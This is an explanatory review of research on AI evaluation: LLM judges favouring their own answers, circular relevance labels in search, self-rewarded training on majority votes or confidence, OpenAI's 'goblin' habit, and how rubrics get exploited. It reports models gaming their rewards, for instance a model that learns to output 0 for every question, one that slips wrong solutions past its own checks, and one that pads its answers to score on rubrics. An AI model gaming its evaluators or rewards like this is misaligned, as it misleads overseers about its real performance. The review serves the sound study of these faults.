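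SILENCER, the remedy in the paper's title, has the models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before settling the answer key. It then combines all their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test. In mathematics, this reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.014 and raised the correlation with the human-made test from 0.79 to 0.94.

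Almost all of the reduction came from combining the tests. Repairing individual questions only brought self-bias down to 0.100. Simple mixing then reduced it to 0.022, and the weights accounted for the rest of the reduction. Much of the effect of combining is dilution, since a model that contributes a seventh of the questions can only benefit from its own mistakes on that seventh. The keys barely improved, from 87.7% to 89.2% correct according to o3-mini, but the wrong answers no longer all favoured the same model. An error that all seven models share will remain in the key.

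### Do explicit criteria make the judge fair?

Many evaluations now use rubrics instead of an overall mark, partly because a judge seems to have little room for favouritism when it only has to decide something like whether a text contains a comma. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether rubrics limit favouritism. They had 12 models each write answers and judge all the models' answers, including their own.

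Pombal and colleagues began with criteria that a program can check. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and they turned each of its hidden tests into a criterion that the code either meets or fails. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the other families' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

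On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. The effect was much larger on the programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B had 6 and GPT-5 had 20.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio of 20 is high partly because it made very few mistakes about other models' work. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so that ratio means it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failures in other families' programs.

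GPT-5's own failures may also have been harder to spot, because a better programmer makes subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero only in the easiest one. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio dropped from 6 to 1.1 in the hardest group, although it was higher in the others. Subtle mistakes may explain a good part of GPT-oss-120B's apparent self-preference, but not GPT-5's.

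HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, is closer to ordinary use. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 human-written criteria, ranging from medical accuracy to tone. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five large judge models from different families as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with the reference scores and subtracted the judge's average leniency.

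Gemma 3 4B, a small model, overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, which could easily change the order of the leading models. The Llama 4 family showed no strong bias. Llama 4 Maverick scored itself within 0.2 points of the reference, and both Llama judges were less likely to pass their own failures than those of other families. Llama 4 Scout overrated itself by 2.6 points, but it overrated two small models from other families by about as much.

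Poor accuracy alone doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 11 points on HealthBench. It was the least accurate judge, and a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will overrate weak models in general, including itself. But it overrated both Llama models by less than 2 points, even though they ranked below it in the reference.

The reference on HealthBench is less reliable than on the other two tests because it consists of opinions from models rather than doctors. Each model family had a vote, which probably hides some of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues removed GPT models from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

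Self-preference also depended on the kind of criterion. It was worst for some topics, including communication, global health and when to refer someone to emergency care. It was also stronger for negative criteria, such as "is overly verbose", which lower an answer's score when met. Criteria about following instructions produced comparatively little. The largest ratios came from programming tests, even though these have a definite right answer. It is much harder to tell whether a program passes a test by reading it than by running it, so a criterion probably has to be easy for the judge to check, as well as objective, to limit self-preference.

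Rubrics were clearly fairer than asking the judge which of two answers was better, but no fairer than asking it for a single score. A panel of five judges helped more. On the programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20 to about 4 when the panel voted. Some of the bias remained because the judges made some of the same mistakes. Even on criteria that every model's answer had failed, they agreed more often than chance would predict, which can only mean they shared errors.

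With more time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. These results could both be right, since a judge that corrects most of its mistakes about other models but a smaller share of its mistakes about itself will make fewer errors in total and still have a higher ratio.

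It is still unclear why judges favour their own answers. Familiar wording may be one reason, and the earlier study of creative writing supports this. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted on the programming problems even when they compared only answers whose wording the judge found highly predictable. Whether a judge recognised its own answer mattered more. They asked nine of the judges which answers were their own, and on the same problems the ratio was 1.9 for answers a judge correctly claimed and 0.7 for those it failed to recognise. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge might be more inclined to claim an answer it already thinks is good.

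### Search engines and their judges

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, saw the problem early because ranking documents and judging their relevance are nearly the same task. To evaluate a search engine, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query. People traditionally make these judgments, which is slow. For one task at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, assessors spent more than 700 hours judging about 86,000 documents.

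Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had GPT-3.5 label the relevance of documents for about one cent each, but warned against relying on such labels alone. A search engine could use the same model to rank documents, and the model would then be grading its own ranking, a problem they called "circularity". It might give that ranking a perfect score, while systems that work differently, for example by matching keywords, could be at a disadvantage.

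They also considered two reasons it might not happen. The labelling model might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it might have access to facts that the search engine lacks. Neither reason is very reassuring, because even an expensive model can reorder the first few results, and a search engine could also collect the extra facts if they can come from an automatic source.

The following year, another group concluded that labels from a model-based tool called UMBRELA could replace human labels at TREC. On 75 systems, rankings based on the two kinds of label had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means the rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 means they disagree on half the pairs.

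Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the agreement was much weaker among the best systems, with a τ of only 0.51 for the top 20. They then simulated every system adopting UMBRELA by sorting each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and evaluating them again. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that human and automatic labels ranked differently rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. The human labels covered only 27 queries, so the exact order of the top systems is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

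The sorting also made the search results better according to the human labels. An honest developer therefore has good reason to build UMBRELA into a search engine, and once enough developers do, its labels no longer show which engine is best. Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit automatic labels, and it ranked fifth by those labels and 28th by human ones. The simulation is more worrying because the problem arises there without anyone trying to exploit the labels.

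*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Clarke and others, 2025) catalogues 14 recurring faults of this kind. It compares circular evaluation to labelling the first ten results of a keyword search as the relevant ones, then giving that search full marks for finding them all. A less obvious fault is the "predictable secret". Evaluators often protect a test by keeping its human-written questions hidden, but this fails if a model can guess them.

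The catalogue includes two company case studies, though neither gives figures. The design company Canva tests its search by having a model invent a document, some similar decoys and a query from someone trying to find the document again. Canva knows the right answer from the start, and the search system contains no language model. Canva later tests changes on real users. Valence, which offers AI coaching for workplaces, found that a judge model rated its coaching more effective than people did. It now uses different models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human labels.

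*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such inflation can get in systems that write reports with citations. The evaluation checks each report against a list of key facts written by people, and whether the citations support the text. A version of a system called Crucible that had access to both the list and the evaluator's instructions scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. Dietz and colleagues don't regard this as a real achievement. When they compared one of its reports with one from the ordinary version of Crucible, they could not agree which contained more relevant facts.

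They gave Crucible this knowledge on purpose, so the near-perfect scores show the most a leak could do, not its usual effect. But they also argue that milder leaks can happen without ill intent. In one TREC task in 2025, Crucible removed citations that failed the evaluator's own check, and its automatic citation score rose from 0.83 to 0.99. The versions that did this were almost impossible to tell apart by that score. In another task, where people checked the citations, versions scored from 0.59 to 0.80.

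An unplanned leak may have occurred in a TREC task that *DoGMaTiQ* examined. Ten of the task's 59 systems were versions of Crucible that ran on Llama, a family of models from Meta. A model wrote the questions that a good report should answer, and an automatic evaluator checked every report against them. When Llama wrote the questions, the ten Llama-based systems got highly inflated scores. Having Claude write them instead removed the inflation, even though the evaluator stayed the same.

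The choice of model to write the questions also affected the ranking of all 59 systems. The ranking from Claude's questions had a τ of 0.73 with the ranking from human-written questions, while the ranking from Llama's had only 0.32. *DoGMaTiQ* attributes the difference mainly to circularity, but Llama's questions were also less tailored to the person who had requested the report, so Llama may just have written worse questions. Running Crucible on Claude would help settle this, but the researchers did not try it. If circularity is to blame, Claude's questions should then favour Crucible in the same way, as the paper predicts.

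The advantage of Claude's questions also nearly disappeared against a stricter standard. The comparison that showed the advantage had used the same automatic evaluator for both rankings and varied only the questions. Against a ranking in which people had also marked the reports, both sets of questions achieved a τ of 0.505, and Claude's did better only on a version of the statistic that gives more weight to the top systems. Switching to a different model family removed the visible favouritism towards ten systems but did not bring the overall ranking any closer to the one people produced.

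## What happens when a model is trained on a reward taken from its own answers?

The marks a model gives its own answers can also serve as its reward in training. Training a model in mathematics normally requires an answer key, and few people can write one for very hard problems, so several methods take the reward from the model's own answers instead.

### One question, eight answers

A *majority-vote reward* is a reward for matching the model's own most frequent answer. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47, because 33 numbers are divisible by 3, 20 by 5, and 6 by both. Someone who forgets to subtract the 6 will answer 53. Training on this question takes four steps:

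1. The model answers the question eight times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. Suppose it answers 53 four times, 47 three times and 50 once.
2. The training program takes the most frequent answer, 53, as the key.
3. Each answer of 53 gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.5, which leaves +0.5 for the answers of 53 and −0.5 for the others. It then adjusts the model to make the answers with a positive number more likely and the rest less likely.

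Training has made the three correct answers less likely. If the model had answered 47 four times and 53 three times, the same steps would have trained it toward the right answer, because the procedure doesn't depend on which of the two is correct.

More answers wouldn't help here. A vote among 64 answers would identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, but that answer may still be 53.

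The method can work because a vote is often right when a single answer is wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will win nearly every large vote. Training on the votes can then raise the model's accuracy on that question from 40% to almost 100%. The same training does harm when the model tends to repeat the same mistake, as with 53.

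### Rewarding confidence

Other methods can score one answer at a time. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Entropy* measures how spread out these probabilities are, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

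A low-entropy reward gives a higher score to answers that the model wrote with more certainty. Related methods reward the probability of the tokens the model chose, or its *self-certainty*, which is how far its probabilities are from being equal across all tokens. All of these methods assume that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. They can also be used for tasks such as essays, which have no short final answer to vote on. But these rewards are as circular as a majority vote. If the model is more certain when it answers 53 than when it answers 47, then 53 gets the higher score, even if 47 is correct.

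### Why the target moves

An ordinary answer key stays the same during training, but here the first update makes 53 more likely, so 53 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly this can happen in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. For a fixed key, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 3, applying it three times raises the probability of answering 53 from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The probability of answering 47 falls from 37.5% to about 19%, then 7.5%, then 3%. Each real training step moves the model only part of the way to the best compromise.

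Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already stated, in a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, that training on majority votes makes the probability of the model's initially most likely answer converge to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues prove a similar theorem, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that each step makes it more likely.

Both results are idealised. With only eight answers per vote, the second most likely answer will sometimes win by luck, and training will then favour it instead. An answer's probability can also rise at every step yet level off below 100% if the increases shrink fast enough.

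Experiments on single questions mostly agree with the theory. He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Confidence scores drift as well. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, recorded a model's confidence during training and saw it rise for about the first 100 steps. A score that was unusually high at the start was therefore ordinary later, although the answers might be no better.

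In another run, they trained a model on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The share of answers that agreed with the majority rose much faster under majority-vote rewards than under rewards for correct answers. When that share reached its ceiling, at around training step 125, accuracy levelled off too. This follows from step 4 of the procedure. If all eight answers agree, each gets a reward of 1, subtracting the average leaves 0, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

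Training on majority votes raised accuracy in that run from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. The 62.7% is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because that model had trained on the answers to the test problems.

### Gains, then collapse

The early gains can be large even on problems outside the training data. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on votes among 32 answers per question, with 16 questions per step. They ran the training separately on three collections of problems and tested each resulting model on other competition problems. For each collection, peak accuracy was about double the starting level. For two of them, it matched the peak accuracy of the same model trained on the true answers.

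The third collection, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. There, accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers kept improving it slowly. As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped to its highest level of the run. The model had begun to write nearly random text, followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question.

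Shafayat and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it was very weak, with a strength of 0.001. According to the formula from He and colleagues, a penalty that weak would let the odds on an answer grow by a factor of e^1000.

The proposition about single questions doesn't explain why the model gave the same answer to every question. Always answering 47 to one question and 12 to the next earns the full reward, and so does answering 0 to everything. The second habit is probably easier to learn, because it also works for questions the model has never seen.

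Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new questions pushes the model towards such a shortcut. When they trained it only on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer for nearly every problem and then stopped changing, with its accuracy still high. They also trained on DAPO with a fixed answer key, made from the original model's votes. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so the changing key seems to have been part of the cause.

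In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own attempts. Its scores rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, one question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain strength with 100 g of water. Another was to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 g of sugar and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both questions was 0. Both answers earned the full reward because the model's other attempts also ended in 0.

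Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model could earn a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. In these two cases, the model could apparently still solve the problems and had only stopped reporting the solutions. The random text in the earlier experiment suggests more extensive damage.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the early gains depend on the model. When the reward came from majority votes, only a model with extra training in mathematics improved and stayed stable. Training on self-certainty rewards collapsed in every setting they tried.

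### Five rewards and their shortcuts

He and colleagues compared five rewards on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Tokens chosen when the probabilities were far from equal | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Likely tokens, and few of them | Very short answers |
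| Average log-probability of the tokens | Likely tokens | Repetitive text |
| Low average entropy | Certainty at each token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of ten tokens scores about 35%, while one of 100 tokens scores about 0.003%, so the model learns to give shorter answers. Averaging over the tokens removes the advantage of short answers but favors repetition. Once a text starts to repeat itself, the model can predict the next token almost perfectly, so further repetition raises the average.

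He and colleagues then adjusted the training settings to try to prevent the decline. Nearly every combination failed eventually, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the problem is fundamental and not a matter of engineering. Their results support this well for the model and rewards they tested, but it is harder to rule out every other design. They also found self-certainty among the slowest to decline, whereas Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse everywhere. He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, which may explain some of the difference.

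In runs of 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but its reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times each, and training collapsed every time with 512 but never with 32. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it deals with others.

In another test, researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these problems made the model give those wrong answers consistently, but its scores on two separate competitions still improved.

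Those improvements are very unlikely to have come from correct votes. One explanation, cited by He and colleagues, is that early gains come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Other research has found that Qwen models, the family used in most of these experiments, can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. The early gains are real, but they are weaker evidence that votes are a good reward than they first appear.

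A model's own verdict can be a better reward when an answer is much easier to check than to find. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model proposed solutions and then checked its own arithmetic. Around training step 200, its verdicts became less reliable as it learned to get wrong solutions past its own checks. Their reliability then recovered, and the share of correct solutions continued to rise. The method was fragile, however, because the smaller of the two base models succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

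The check in Countdown depends on arithmetic, which stays the same as the model changes. A survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes rewards as easier to exploit when they depend less on independent evidence.

### When wrong votes still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training a model on its own majority votes raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. This could not have happened if training had only made the model converge on the answer it already found most likely for each question.

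Their explanation is that all the questions train the same model, and each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model answered it. A wrong vote on one question therefore does little harm if the updates from the rest of the batch are useful.

Wrong votes can also cancel one another out. A hundred pushes of equal size in the same direction add up to 100 units, while a hundred pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about 10. Wilson and colleagues measure the remaining damage by R, the size of the misdirected part of a training step relative to the step that the true answers would produce:

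R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with a wrong majority. The misdirected push from a wrong vote has typical size s_e, and the push from a true answer has typical size s_g. The symbol ρ_e measures how far the pushes from errors share a direction, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and ρ_g measures the same for the pushes from true answers.

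Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, both kinds of push are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value Wilson and colleagues measured before training. The table shows R for unrelated errors and for errors that share a direction as much as the true answers do.

| Questions per step | R if ρ_e = 0 | R if ρ_e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

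Large enough batches remove almost all the damage from unrelated errors. But if the errors share a direction, R levels off at 0.30 as batches grow.

Wilson and colleagues then measured the errors in real models. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the errors from wrong votes were about 30 to 60 times less aligned with one another than the pushes from true answers, and about as unrelated as they would be under random rewards. In all five models they examined, before any training, the average step from majority votes pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, as the average step from true answers.

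They also damaged a set of true rewards on purpose and measured the effect by the cosine of the angle between two steps. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share according to answer length reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 31% that way reduced it to −0.13. The pattern of the errors mattered much more than their number. Majority voting scored 0.997. A self-certainty reward scored lower, at 0.90, probably because a preference for confident answers affects every question in a similar way.

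Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes and, separately, on the true answers. They then tested it on problems that, with a few exceptions, were not in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

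Training on the true answers still gave better results. On the full set of 500 test problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true answers. This largely agrees with He and colleagues, since the model mainly learned that its first attempt should be the answer it already gave most often. It also learned something new, which the analysis of single questions doesn't allow for.

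On this account, votes can stand in for true answers only if the model's mistakes are specific to individual questions and each batch is large enough for the mistakes to cancel out, which in this model meant well above about 50 questions. Wilson and colleagues recommend a fresh and varied supply of questions, with votes from the current model. They expect trouble if a misconception affects many questions, or if the model returns to the same questions until its errors build up.

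Some of this advice conflicts with the other experiments. Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy and more stable training from the original model's votes, but Wilson and colleagues found that such votes provided far less of the useful training signal. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on the same 32 problems hundreds of times without collapsing, while training on larger collections failed. A model may learn wrong answers to a few familiar problems without losing its general skill, so the two groups may be describing different kinds of damage.

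The two sets of results are consistent about the collapse itself. When the model answers 0 to everything, the error is the same on every question, so no batch size can cancel it. Votes could therefore be nearly as good as true answers early in training and become harmful once the model becomes more likely to give the same answer to every question.

Wilson and colleagues did not follow training that far. Their 20 steps of 256 questions covered 5,120 questions, while accuracy on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per step, too few for errors to cancel well within a step, although they could still cancel over several steps. When Wilson and colleagues measured how errors accumulated over nine steps, the errors were already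 building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### Creature words in ChatGPT

All these experiments used small models, and the researchers often continued training until the model failed. Recycled outputs can also affect a commercial product without making it collapse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the models behind ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

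After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at first, but use of the words grew further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

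The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI also examined the rewards it had used in training and compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that contained these words, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company describes a loop that could spread the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some high-scoring answers contain a creature word. The model then uses the word more often, and some of its answers become examples for further training, which makes the word even more likely. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many with "goblin"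 and "gremlin". The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI designed the reward to encourage a personality, whereas the experiments above derived theirs from the model's existing answers. The case still shows how recycled outputs can strengthen a habit. But a rewarded habit can also spread to other situations without recycled examples, and the account doesn't separate the two effects. Either could explain why the words appeared without the Nerdy instructions.

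OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

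## When is it right to write criteria after reading the outputs?

Nobody at OpenAI would have listed "does not mention goblins" as a criterion before reading ChatGPT's answers. Similarly, the summarising team could have planned for a week without seeing any summaries and still not guessed that its system would merge two drug trials into one. A rule against reading outputs before writing criteria would have prevented the circular checklist, but the team's criteria would then have missed this failure.

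Reading the outputs also reveals ambiguities in criteria that seemed clear. If a summary links to a newspaper's front page, the team must decide whether that meets the criterion "cites a source", a question it had no reason to consider earlier.

### Discovering criteria by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models as they wrote criteria for a small task. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each person or thing. The model had been instructed not to treat hashtags as names. The participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and chooses automatic checks that match those marks.

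The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, though in EvalGen they had to finish the process and start again to do so. The same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behavior.

Hashtags caused one such change. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to pick out Nike at all, while another wanted the name without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the hash sign. The first participant worked out this preference only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third, who was unsure about the same point.

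Two participants had a criterion that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

The change concerning hashtags is better justified than the other. The outputs showed that the instructions had left a question about hashtags open, and the participants can answer it by considering what the list of names is for. In the other case, they seem to have lowered the standard because the model failed to meet it. The original rule may have been too strict, since the instructions asked for things with an entry in a source like Wikipedia, which also covers coffee and rain. But the participants could have made that argument before anyone saw an output. If every output had contained only proper nouns, they would have had no reason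 to relax the rule.

Refusing to change a criterion can also distort grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that the criteria would settle with more time. They compare evaluation to a legal system, where new cases keep forcing judges to refine their standards. Their study of nine people working on one task for 40 minutes is good evidence that criteria drift happens quickly, but it can't show that the drift never ends.

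### Before and after

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated writing criteria before reading outputs from revising them afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian or tutor each read requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request, from three different models, and added or revised criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

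The table shows how many criteria the average dietitian wrote on some of the topics.

| Topic | Before reading answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Asking the person follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Some of the later criteria corrected the answers. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should not include them. Other criteria required something the answers already did. One answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. That may well be good advice she hadn't thought of, but she might equally have approved of a different order if she had seen it first.

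The language models did only the second of these things, writing criteria about what the answers contained and none about missing or wrong content. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted to keep out. Another's required a breakdown of the next steps in solving an equation, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the pupil could do it.

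Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they had seen real drift or something closer to overfitting, but leave the question open. Their design can't answer it, partly because no group revised its criteria without seeing any answers, so some of the additions may just reflect further thought. They recommend that experts write criteria from the request alone and come back later to look for errors and omissions, and that language models write criteria only before seeing outputs. Nobody has yet tested whether this order produces better evaluations. The models also dated from 2024 and had only brief instructions, so newer ones might detect more.

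### Failures that nobody listed

An omission from the criteria does more harm in training, because the model has thousands of chances to exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a judge model to score each answer against a rubric specific to the question. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it.

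On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 2.91 in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance, 0.85 in accuracy and 1.02 in overall quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics counted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Suppose a rubric has nine points for facts to mention and one for avoiding errors. An accurate answer that mentions five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while a rambling answer that mentions eight and gets several other things wrong scores 8.

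Poor marking doesn't explain the result, since the judge used in training agreed with the three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The verdicts given without a rubric also come from models rather than patients or doctors. But *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for long answers among the persistent biases of judge models. Here the judges preferred the shorter answers, which makes their verdict more credible. The link to missing penalties is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether quality recovered.

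The experiment supports reading outputs, but it also matters which outputs people read. A program had generated these rubrics from reference answers. Good answers show what an answer should contain, but they don't show the many ways it can go wrong. Some failures appear only after training begins, when the model starts to earn points by padding its answers.

### Revising a rubric without following the model

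*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric during training, using the model's latest answers. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it the point anyway. Changing a phrase such as "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" makes this mistake less likely.

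Fan and Yoon warn that such revisions could drift towards whatever the model already does. They guard against this in four ways:

- A revision may clarify the wording of a criterion, but it must preserve the requirement in the initial rubric.
- Weights may change, but something merely nice to have can never outweigh a comparable requirement that an answer must meet.
- A bank of multiple-choice questions stays the same throughout. A small model tries to answer them from the response alone, much like the reader quiz for the summaries.
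- A new wording takes effect only if it brings the judge closer to a panel's verdicts on a separate set of responses.

Fan and Yoon also add weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails more often than average, whereas the summarising team built its checklist from the features its system showed most often. If the model fails 60% of the criteria in one group and 40% on average, that group gains weight.

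On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers, this method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary training with a fixed rubric. But the best of three other training algorithms came within 2 points of it, and Fan and Yoon ran each setup only once.

They also trained a fresh model with the final rubric, without revising it further. On a hard set of medical conversations it scored 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training with a fixed rubric. These are single runs, so the result is only a hint that a rubric revised to catch one model's latest mistakes may not be better for a model that is starting again.

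Liu and colleagues instead keep the recorded preferences fixed. They start with pairs of answers to the same question and a record of which answer was preferred. A language model identifies how the two answers differ and turns the differences into a short rubric. They then apply the rubric to the pair and discard any rubric that doesn't reproduce the recorded preference.

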